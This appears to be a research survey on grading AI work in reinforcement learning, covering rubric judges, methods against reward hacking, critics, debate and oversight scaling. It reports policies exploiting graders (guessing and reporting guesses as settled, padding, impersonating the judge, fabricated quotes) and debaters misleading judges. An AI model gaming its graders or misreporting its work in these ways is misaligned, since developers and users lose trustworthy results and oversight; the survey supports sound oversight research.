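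The judge didn't inspect the company's records, the same arrangement that failed in Mohammadi's test. An agent could have earned credit for claiming to process a return that it never processed. The researchers also didn't collect gold scores for the same tasks from human experts or a stronger judge. But they did run the model on outside benchmarks that check what agents actually do. Its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on a retail customer-service test and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of long tasks across 32 applications. GPT-5-mini had no part in those scores, so the policy must have learned more than how to get high grades from it. However, training covered the tasks only once, and overoptimization often appears later in a run.

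Surge AI, the data company behind CoreCraft, explains how its experts write rubrics in a second paper. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, give four principles:

- Each criterion should test the smallest meaningful unit, which is not always the smallest possible one. If one criterion asks for a price and another asks for the correct price, a confident wrong answer gets half the credit.
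- Criteria should reflect what the user wants. Someone who fluently summarizes an economics article in Spanish and asks to improve their Spanish does not need a list of beginner's vocabulary.
- The rubric's author should test the judge in both directions. After the judge grades a sample answer correctly, the author edits the answer so that the right verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.
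- Tasks should be hard enough that models only sometimes succeed.

Mahmoud and colleagues' findings suggested splitting compound criteria, but the first principle complicates this. If the parts are too small, the rubric itself rewards half-met requirements.

The paper's own experiment used about 900 single-reply prompts, mostly in business writing and scheduling, with 10 to 40 criteria each. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model met 73.4% of the criteria, up from 57.9%, and scored 8 and 10 points higher on two outside tests of instruction following. The researchers checked for exploitation by reading a sample of answers from before and after training, and saw no systematic decline in quality. They report no blind grading by experts, and judge models scored both outside tests, so the independent evidence is weaker than for CoreCraft. The gains also come from a single training run.

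### Combining programs with a judge

Programs can also be poor graders. At Scale AI, coding models wrote 603 grading programs, all of which gave full marks to a correct reference answer. Shi and colleagues then changed the most important number in the finished work for 38 tasks, an error that would make a real financial document useless. None of the 38 programs failed the altered work. Twenty-five still gave it full marks, and the other 13 lowered its score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because they averaged the check on that number with many others.

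Judges can assess things that no program can, but they score inconsistently. Scale AI's production judge gave three identical copies of one file scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

Shi and colleagues therefore combine the two. Experts write the rubric, programs grade every item they can check accurately, and a judge grades the rest after a person has confirmed that the judge can see the relevant files. Before using a program, the developers check that it gives a damaged file a lower score. Shi and colleagues also recommend hard gates, which fail the whole work if a central fact is wrong, so that an agent can't make up for a false headline figure with good formatting.

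The earlier example of moving a company's accounts to new software shows what this division achieves. Suppose the company has 5,000 invoices and 40 old payments that nobody has matched to a customer.

| Part of the assignment | Grader | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Every invoice arrives with the right amount, date and customer | Program | 4 |
| No other record changes | Program | 2 |
| The 40 unclear payments get sensible treatment | Judge | 2 |
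| The handover memo explains what the client needs to know | Judge | 2 |

Early in training, many attempts lose or duplicate invoices, so the program checks account for most of the difference between scores, and the policy learns to move data correctly. Eventually every attempt passes both checks and gets the same 0.6 from them. After that, only the judge's scores determine which attempts are reinforced.

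Suppose two kinds of attempt remain. A careful one matches 28 payments and lists the other 12 in the memo as unresolved. A bold one guesses all 40 and reports that everything is settled. The judge can't distinguish a guess from a finding, so it gives the bold attempt 1.0. It gives the careful one 0.8 because 12 payments are still open. An accountant who traced the payments would give the careful attempt 1.0 and the bold one 0.6. Training on the judge's scores therefore teaches the policy to guess and to report its guesses as findings.

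Giving the judge less weight doesn't solve this. In a group with two attempts of each kind, the average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the bold attempts get an advantage of +1 and the careful ones −1. If the judged parts counted for only 4% of the total, the scores would be 1.0 and 0.98, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A small weight protects the policy only while the program checks still give the attempts different scores, or if the developer uses a version of GRPO without that division. Hard gates don't help at this stage either, because every attempt passes them.

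A better option is to give programs more to check. The developer could include ten payments whose correct customers it already knows and have a program grade those. The bold policy would then lose credit for wrong guesses. A program could also compare the number of unresolved payments in the memo with the number in the database. A judge would still have to decide whether the memo put the right problems first.

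This remaining weakness matters more for some tasks than for others. Most of the value of an accounts transfer lies in the records, which programs can check, so hybrid grading could improve a policy a lot before the judge became the bottleneck. The judge would become the bottleneck much sooner in a market analysis, because programs can check little of what matters there.

### How many scores it takes to learn a judge

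Long attempts take a lot of compute, so policies will probably receive fewer scores on them than on short answers. Policies may still get enough trial and error to learn what the judge rewards. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) found that a capable agent can learn a judge's preferences from a few hundred scores.

In an experiment at the research company Fulcrum, an agent wrote instructions that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used to write poems. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the poems against a rubric that the agent couldn't see. The agent studied the scores, revised its instructions and tried again until it chose to stop or ran out of scores, and no model's weights changed during the process.

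In one run, Claude Fable 5 was scored by the hardest of five judges, whose rubric rewarded features of John Milton's style. It first tried several broad styles, then looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, added them to the instructions and tested the effect of removing them. The average score rose from 3.3 in the first batch to 6.2 on new topics, which closed 91% of the gap between instructions written without guidance and those written with the rubric in view. The agent used 478 of its 1,000 budgeted scores, whereas CoreCraft's single pass through its training tasks produced 16,000 scores.

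Hiding a rubric is therefore a weak defense against an agent that can see its scores and experiment. This applies only loosely to ordinary training, because a policy trained with GRPO doesn't read its scores or plan tests around them, so it probably learns less from each one. The poetry rubrics also gave separate credit for each feature, which made them easier to work out. Fable 5 stopped improving at the largest budget, so more scores didn't always help.

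Girit and colleagues had no measure of the poems' quality apart from the judge, so their results show how easily an agent can learn what a judge scores highly, not how easily it can exploit the judge's errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes such exploitation by an agent that searched for software defects. The agent raised its score by adopting wording that the judge scored highly, but its precision in finding defects did not change. The developers also had reason to overestimate the judge, because they had adjusted it until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small part of the test material. On the full set, it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

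## Training methods that make a grader harder to exploit

Training against the best available judge is often too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get better results from an imperfect one. They have tried varying the criteria from step to step, repairing rubrics before training starts, and changing what the grader looks for as the policy changes.

A training method that makes a grader harder to exploit can slow the fall in the gold score after its peak, or it can raise the peak. A slower fall helps a developer who doesn't know when to stop training, but not one who already stops at the peak. A higher peak improves the best policy the developer can get. In Gao and colleagues' formula, a better grader does both, because lowering β makes the peak later and higher. The experiments below show that one effect can occur without the other. Only a higher peak does much to counter the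 pessimists' prediction that progress will level off.

### Varying the criteria

With a fixed rubric, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns credit at every training step. Many criteria are also generic, so a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on thousands of prompts. *Rubric Dropout*, from Scale AI, tests a simple remedy: leaving randomly chosen criteria out of the reward at each step.

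The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on held-out prompts and rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, supplied the gold score. In the untreated medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. The gap grew from 29 points to as much as 44. In science, the gold score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. By then the policy was filling its answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer hit the length limit.

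In the treated runs, the training code dropped about 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculated the reward from the rest. GPT-4o-mini marks the whole rubric in one call, so dropping criteria requires no extra judging.

All 16 answers to a prompt share one selection of criteria, because GRPO compares the answers' scores. Suppose the code instead chose criteria separately for each answer, and two identical market analyses met criteria with weights of 5 and 2 but missed one with a weight of 3. If the code dropped the missed criterion for the first analysis, that analysis would score 1.0. If it dropped the criterion with a weight of 5 for the second, that analysis would score 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. GRPO would then reinforce the first analysis and discourage the second, although they are identical. With a shared selection, both get the same score, and the selection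 changes only at the next step.

Dropout makes some answers' leads less dependable than others, though it doesn't change which answers score higher on average, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one answer leads another by four points, and the code drops each criterion half the time. If the lead comes from one criterion with a weight of 4, it disappears on about half the steps, but if it comes from four criteria with a weight of 1 each, it disappears completely on only about one step in 16. A trick aimed at a single criterion should therefore be harder to learn than a broad improvement, though the researchers offer this as an intuition and not an established explanation.

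These are the gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late science score by up to 7 points, and much of this gain came from criteria that require analysis. At step 600, the gold judge accepted 55.9% of criteria that required a comparison, up from 41.9% without dropout. But dropout barely raised the peak scores. The largest rise was 2.3 points in the table and 3.3 points across all model sizes, for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy in science. Differences of that size could easily be chance in single runs. The science policies trained with dropout still fell 16 to 18 points from their peaks, compared with 21.5 for the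 one trained without it. Dropout mostly slows the decline, so the choice of stopping point matters less, but a developer who stops at the right time gains little.

The medical gains are less reliable. The largest was for a 4-billion-parameter policy, whose late score was 26.2 with dropout and 23.2 without it. When the researchers repeated the dropout run, it averaged only 23.1. Nearly all the other results come from one run each, and no people graded the answers.

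Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse still. A variant called block dropout removes similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways and the code drops each independently with a probability of one half, all three disappear one time in eight, whereas dropping them as a block removes all three half the time. In the reported comparisons, block dropout added another 0.8 to 2.8 points to the late gold score.

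### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout leaves a badly written criterion as it is. To find out which mistakes a rubric would miss, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have a language model produce them before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, works on one prompt's rubric at a time:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and explains what is wrong with it.
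2. The usual judge checks that the answer really gets full marks.
3. A second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repairer revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
5. The revision stands only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, the original rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric catches this error. Rubrics hardly grew (on one benchmark, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7), so the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

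On nine sets of paired answers, judges using the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% using the original rubrics and 74.0% using those from the best competing method. Most of the gain came from having the attacker write out the flawed answer. When it only described possible flaws, accuracy was 71.7%.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 prompts with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competitor. All three models also improved on HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on that benchmark rose from 28.9 to 32.2.

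These higher final scores don't show whether repair raises the peak. Three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128 come to only about 47 updates, and Yang and colleagues don't report how the scores changed along the way. The policies may just have learned faster with the repaired rubrics. Finding out would require training for several hundred steps with the original and repaired rubrics and comparing the peaks.

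The repairs are also limited to flaws the attacker can find. The attacker, second judge, repairer and reviewer all use the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by default, so a flaw that this model can't detect will remain after every round. The one advantage of repairing the rubric before training, rather than during it, is that the developer can do it once and reuse the rubric in every later run.

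### A critic that learns where the policy is weak

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, keeps training the attacker throughout the run. The attacker is the critic, a second language model trained alongside the policy. The policy writes an answer, the critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it, and an outside validator checks that point. The critic earns the reward if it has found a real error, and otherwise the policy does.

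The method relies on a simple fact about the strictest possible reward, which an answer earns only by meeting every criterion:

all criteria met = the smallest of (c₁, c₂, …, cₖ)

Each c is 1 or 0, as in the basic rubric reward. An answer meets all the criteria only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so a good enough critic removes the need to check the others. Unlike a weighted sum, this reward also gives no credit for easy points when an answer contains a serious mistake.

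In the first test, models wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the validator checked claims against Wikipedia. RLAC raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% using 77,000 checks. Checking every fact in every answer raised it to 86.7% and took 439,000 checks. Training against an ordinary reward model raised it to only 72.3%. In the second test, the critic proposed inputs that might break a program. RLAC raised the model's average on coding benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran 40 times as many tests. RLAC also requires compute to train a second model, which partly offsets the savings from running fewer checks.

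Wu and colleagues also froze the critic to see whether it needed to keep learning. In the coding test, the share of the frozen critic's proposals that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, as the policy learned to avoid the kinds of mistake the critic looked for. The share for the learning critic stayed above 39%. In the biography test with a smaller policy, the policy trained against the frozen critic averaged 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 against the learning critic. Because it said less, a slightly higher share of its facts were correct, 82.5% compared with 81.7%.

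RLAC seems to raise the attainable score. On the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy dipped briefly at the start, then rose for the rest of the run and ended higher than with checking everything. No people graded the results, but checks against Wikipedia and working code are harder to exploit than a judge's opinion.

However, RLAC depends heavily on its validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the policy performed slightly worse than before training. RLAC greatly reduces the work of checking where checking is possible, but it doesn't make more kinds of work checkable. For example, a critic could point out that a market analysis gives weak reasons for customers to switch suppliers, but no validator could settle whether that criticism was right.

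### Rewriting criteria as the policy changes

Other methods keep the judge and revise its criteria during the run. *DR Tulu*, the system for research reports, continually adds criteria that penalize newly detected exploits, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model reads reports on the policy's recent behavior and rewords the criteria that allowed an exploit. It also keeps a record of exploits so it can penalize them more heavily if they return.

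Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, show that loose wording and lenient judging can earn a policy credit for things it didn't do. One rubric required the policy to ask where a patient lived, and the judge gave it credit for only remarking that medical guidelines differ between regions. To see how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers from training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever a particular criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

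Their remedy has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest counts. Between stages of training, a model also rewrites vague criteria using the policy's latest answers, and keeps a change only if it improves agreement with reference judgments. Compared with training against an unchanging judge, this raised accuracy on PubMedQA by 6 to 20 points, depending on the model. PubMedQA has an answer key, so judging errors can't explain the gain. The improvement on HealthBench-Hard was smaller, at about 3 points. (*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) takes a related precaution by showing the judge only the context it needs for each criterion.)

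*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of delay with a higher peak. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses the rubric to write a good reference answer to each prompt. At each step, a judge compares this answer with the policy's highest-scoring attempt. If the attempt has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a veto, which cuts the reward of any answer that breaks it to zero. For instance, when a user asked for a sports broadcast script, the policy met the criterion by writing a Python script, so the judge added a veto on programming scripts. If there is no exploit, the judge turns the most important difference in quality into a sharper criterion.

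Li, Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 300 steps and had Gemini 3 Pro compare its answers with GPT-4.1's. With the original rubrics, the model's win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. With CARE, it rose from 24% at step 100 to 35% at step 200 and 45% at step 300, much higher than the original rubrics' peak, and was still rising when training ended. Three separate runs with CARE gave almost identical results.

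They also tested each half of the method alone. With repairs only, the win rate held fairly steady but leveled off well below CARE's. With sharper criteria only, it rose quickly, peaked around step 200 and then fell. Repairing loopholes prevented the decline, but the policy also needed new criteria to keep improving. This may be why dropout, which adds no new criteria, raises the peak win rate so little.

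CARE increases the time per step by 41%, not counting the time spent writing the reference answers. Human reviewers accepted 199 of 200 sampled reference answers. They also agreed with 99% of the judge's decisions about exploits when it had a reference answer, and 67% when it did not, but they did not grade the trained policy's answers. The dependence on GPT-4.1 is a bigger limitation. The trained policy wins 45% of comparisons with the reference answers, so it has not yet surpassed them, and a developer training its strongest model would have no better model to write them.

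*HarnessRL* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts hints and prompt selection as well as the rubric. Its system gives the policy temporary hints when every attempt at a prompt misses a criterion, selects a prompt less often once the policy has mastered it, and rewrites criteria that reward something superficial. It measures the effect of each important change on the current policy before accepting it. Without this check and the system's memory of earlier changes, nearly all the benefit disappeared, and 22% of late rubric changes undid recent ones.

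They also ran *AMARIS*, which changes only the rubric, on the same training tasks. These are average scores for a 4-billion-parameter policy on five outside benchmarks:

| Method | Best score | Score at step 500 | Cluster-hours to best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics | 43.9 | 43.8 | 20.4 |
| *AMARIS* | 46.5 | 46.0 | 17.9 |
| HarnessRL | 49.8 | 49.4 | 17.5 |

The fixed-rubric policy hardly declined, but it had reached 43.8 by step 400 and gained nothing from another 100 steps. *AMARIS* reached a higher score with less computing time, including the time spent rewriting the rubrics. By the earlier definition, the grader was the bottleneck in this experiment, and rewriting the criteria partly relieved it. HarnessRL's larger gain is harder to attribute. A version that changed only the rubric reached 47.2, so better grading could account for a little over half of the gain over fixed rubrics.

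These higher peaks are unlikely to be an artifact of judging. Two of the five benchmarks have answer keys and a third uses programs to check the answers, and HarnessRL raised all three by 5 to 6 points. Its advantage over fixed rubrics also didn't shrink when the policy roughly doubled in size to 9 billion parameters, where it was 5.9 points. People checked parts of the system but did not grade the trained policies. Two annotators ranked answers from 240 groups and agreed with the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5, almost as well as with each other. In a separate review, annotators found that 82.5% of the accepted rubric changes addressed the problem they were meant to fix.

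Even with HarnessRL, the training rewards matched Claude Sonnet 5's ranking on only 48.9% of answer pairs, compared with 38.4% for fixed rubrics. Most of the remaining pairs were ties or errors, so a better grader could still agree with Sonnet 5 much more often. Gemma 4 31B, which judged the answers and rewrote the criteria, was also several times larger than either policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could keep improving the rubrics for a policy as capable as itself.

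## Using AI to help people grade work they struggle to check

Several of the best ways to improve a grader during training require a model stronger than the policy. A developer without one can use human graders, but they often can't tell whether a difficult answer is right. Some researchers hope that people with AI help can reliably grade work that neither could grade alone. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists this as a way to strengthen human raters, and says it should work best where the person and the AI have complementary strengths.

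People wouldn't have to grade every answer. Developers could use a few thousand accurate grades to train a judge to grade the rest, to find where an existing judge goes wrong, or as the gold score for deciding when to stop training.

### What people have to improve on

Paying people to grade with AI help is worthwhile only if they grade better than a model alone. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, measured how close models come to expert grades on four open-ended tests. An error of 0 means perfect agreement, and an error of 1 means the grade was off by the full length of the scale.

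| Work | GPT-4.1's error | Non-experts' error |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.159 |
| Long biology answers | 0.120 | 0.187 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | – |
| Agents' attempts to order DNA | 0.038 | – |

The non-experts were three administrative assistants, who graded the essays, and three research assistants with little biology training, who graded the biology answers. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders, the model led by 3 points on essays and 1.5 on biology, though the biology lead could easily be due to chance. The model cost less than a thousandth as much.

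GPT-4.1 got these results from a single request containing the instructions, the rubric and the answer. More elaborate designs usually did no better and sometimes did much worse. On the harmful requests, splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria raised the error to 0.235, and automatically tuning the instructions raised it to 0.469. Dev and colleagues suspect the tuning overfitted to the model-written examples it used, and that longer rubrics sometimes added noise. Grading one item at a time did seem to help smaller models on the biology test, cutting Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the whole list at once.

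These results come from work that was much easier to grade than a frontier model's research, because schoolchildren wrote the essays and a small, older model wrote the biology answers. None of the work came from a policy trained against the graders, either.

Experts still have an advantage on answers that are partly right. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) compared graders on about 800 high-school students' explanations of cellular respiration. The AI graders agreed with an expert on very good and very bad answers but less often on middling ones. A second expert didn't have this weakness, and giving the AI more examples from the same task reduced it. Human grades may therefore be most useful for correcting an AI judge on middling work, which a policy also tends to produce when a task is hard enough to teach it something.

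### A critic that points out flaws

The simplest kind of help is a second model that reads the answer and tells the human grader what might be wrong with it. OpenAI built an early example called CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained to review computer code:

1. Contractors edited model-written code to insert subtle bugs, and described each one.
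2. The critic wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. The same contractors ranked the critiques, knowing which bug a good one should find.
4. A reward model learned to predict those rankings, and the critic trained against it.
5. When reviewing new code, the critic searched over 28 candidate critiques for a good balance between finding more problems and inventing fewer.

Because the contractors planted the bugs, they had a known answer to grade against, which this task normally lacks. An expert could do the same with a market analysis by deleting the most dangerous competitor from it and rewarding a critic for noticing the omission. But planted flaws may differ from the ones models produce naturally, as the inserted bugs did.

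CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it also reported more problems that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its draft wrote more complete reviews than those working alone, and included fewer nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did by itself. This supports the idea that AI can help people grade work they struggle to check, since the contractors and CriticGPT each made up for a weakness in the other.

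OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second person lowered a "flawless" answer's rating that much only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because people reviewed only the answers it had flagged, and a convincing but mistaken critique may have swayed some of them. McAleese and colleagues also didn't train a policy on critic-assisted grades, so they assume that catching more bugs would produce a better policy.

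How much the AI tells the grader seems to matter. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested several kinds of help on 280 fact-checking examples. Only a search tool with evidence selected by the AI clearly improved accuracy over no help, raising it to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence did not clearly improve accuracy, perhaps because people followed the AI even when it was wrong.

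### Debate before a judge

Debate gives the helper an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. It usually works like this:

1. Two copies of a model get the same question and opposite answers to defend.
2. Each makes its case and then replies to the other for a fixed number of rounds.
3. A person or a weaker model reads the exchange and picks the winner.
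4. If the debate is part of training, the winner gets the reward.

The judge can then focus on the point in dispute. Suppose a market analysis predicts that customers will switch suppliers to save money, and the opposing model replies that the fee for leaving a contract early exceeds the savings. The judge can look up the fee without knowing the industry.

The first experiments with language models as debaters and judges gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes two from 2024. Akbir Khan's team found gains when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, while Zachary Kenton's team found weak gains or none when the judge could see everything. Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful evidence from the hidden passage, which would fit the fact-checking result.

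Elasky and colleagues then tested a looser format on programming and logic problems, in which a critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. Judges who heard from the critic as well as the answer's author scored 7 to 16 points higher in three of five model pairings than judges who heard only from the author, and no better in the other two. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In one pairing where the critic had no effect, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of reviewed verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and none of the tasks was open-ended.

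With people as judges, debate has been more consistently useful. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 did the arguing, and judges chose between two statements before and after reading it:

| Judge and kind of help | Correct before | Correct after |
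|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate and a confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| People, advice from one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The first two gains and GPT-5.2's were statistically significant. But 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and both AI judges were far more accurate before the debate than people were after it. An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while one-sided advice didn't help. With debate, AI judges given human-like profiles reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people.

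So debate helps people, but these two studies don't show that assisted people grade better than AI alone, which the bet requires. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic, and the models may have learned the facts in training. People might have more to add on questions that models can't already answer.

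Developers can also choose which human grades to use. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments people were at least 85% confident in after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgments remained. A judge trained on those judgments would learn mostly from cases people found easy.

The most direct evidence that debate can protect a grader during training comes from mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both solver and critic, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the solver learned to exploit the judge. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained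 text impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training with a verifier reached a peak of 77.3%. Debate therefore helped mainly by preventing the decline, and raised the peak only a little.

### When the helper misleads the grader

The main objection to the bet is that a helper skilled enough to explain a mistake can also argue for a wrong answer. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI-written debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick: repeating an early claim as an anchor, including logical fallacies, adding jargon or padding the argument. Across 369 people, the tricks moved verdicts toward the side using them by 8.6 percentage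 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical debate might contain weaker tricks. But they wrote the tricks into the instructions, whereas a policy in training would have thousands of attempts to find what works best. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, until they limited it to 150 words. With a weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solver's answer.

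The best reply is that removing the helper doesn't remove the persuasion, because the policy already writes the answer, and without an opponent it learned to impersonate the judge. The worst arrangement is probably a single persuasive adviser, which lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6% in experiments by Carro and colleagues. In a debate, both sides can use the same tricks. These only add noise to the grades if they help truth and falsehood equally, but they are dangerous if they work better for the false side.

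Better procedures could also limit the damage. In the detective debates, speaking order mattered more than any of the tricks. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A developer can correct for that by showing each debate to some people in one order and to others in the reverse order. People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Instructions to start with the evidence might therefore help, although Liu and colleagues didn't test them. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studies people checking an AI they know to be usually right, suggests training models to copy how the most successful human judges work. Warning people about tricks may help less, since only 30% of those in the detective study could tell which side had used one.

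### As the gap in ability grows

All of these experiments used particular pairs of helpers and judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how oversight changes as the overseen model pulls ahead. They had models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and rated both with the Elo system from chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

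Equal ratings give the overseer an even chance, and a 400-point deficit gives it about 9%. But these are ratings for skill at one game, and general ability translates into that skill at a different rate for each game and each role. The researchers took general ability from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. These are their estimates for an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability:

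| Game | Overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is almost no oversight, even though it is far higher than the others, because a judge who guesses wins half the time. The estimates also assume the best use of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Success falls further as the capability gap grows.

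The trend within debate is more encouraging, because on most of the question sets, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating the judge. On code, stronger models gained more as attackers than as inspectors, but this was because more of their backdoors worked rather than because they hid them better.

The games are too artificial for the percentages to predict how often a real grader would fail. The researchers told the models to deceive, and in Wargames "escaping" meant writing plans for another model to narrate. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and votes for a chatbot's answers are a rough measure of intelligence. None of the games involved training a policy on the overseer's verdicts.

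Even so, the size of the gap probably matters more for people than for AI judges. A developer can use each generation of models to judge the next and keep the gap roughly constant. People won't improve at that rate, so they will rely on their AI helpers for more of the checking and find it harder to notice when a helper is wrong.

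## Expert grading of real work as a check on training gains

Model judges can share a weakness with the policy they grade, and people who rely on an AI helper can pick up its mistakes. A developer can avoid both problems by giving finished work to professionals who don't know whether a person or a model produced it. Their verdict is the closest thing to a gold score for most open-ended work, because they can open the spreadsheet or building plan in the right software and know which mistakes a client would care about. Hiding the author keeps their opinions of AI out of the grade. As long as their grades stay out of training, the policy also isn't rewarded for exploiting what these particular graders overlook.

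The client's results from using the work would be an even better measure than expert grades, but they can take years to learn. Experts also get tired, disagree with one another and favor polished work.

### Office work beside a professional's

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this kind. Professionals from 44 occupations turned their own work into its 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. A task takes a professional seven hours on average, and sometimes several weeks.

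Human experts graded 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation:

1. A model works from the same request and files as the professional.
2. Another expert in that occupation sees both deliverables without labels.
3. The expert ranks them and explains the choice in writing. This takes more than an hour on average.

Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 paper, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. Current models are much stronger, so that figure is now mainly useful as a baseline.

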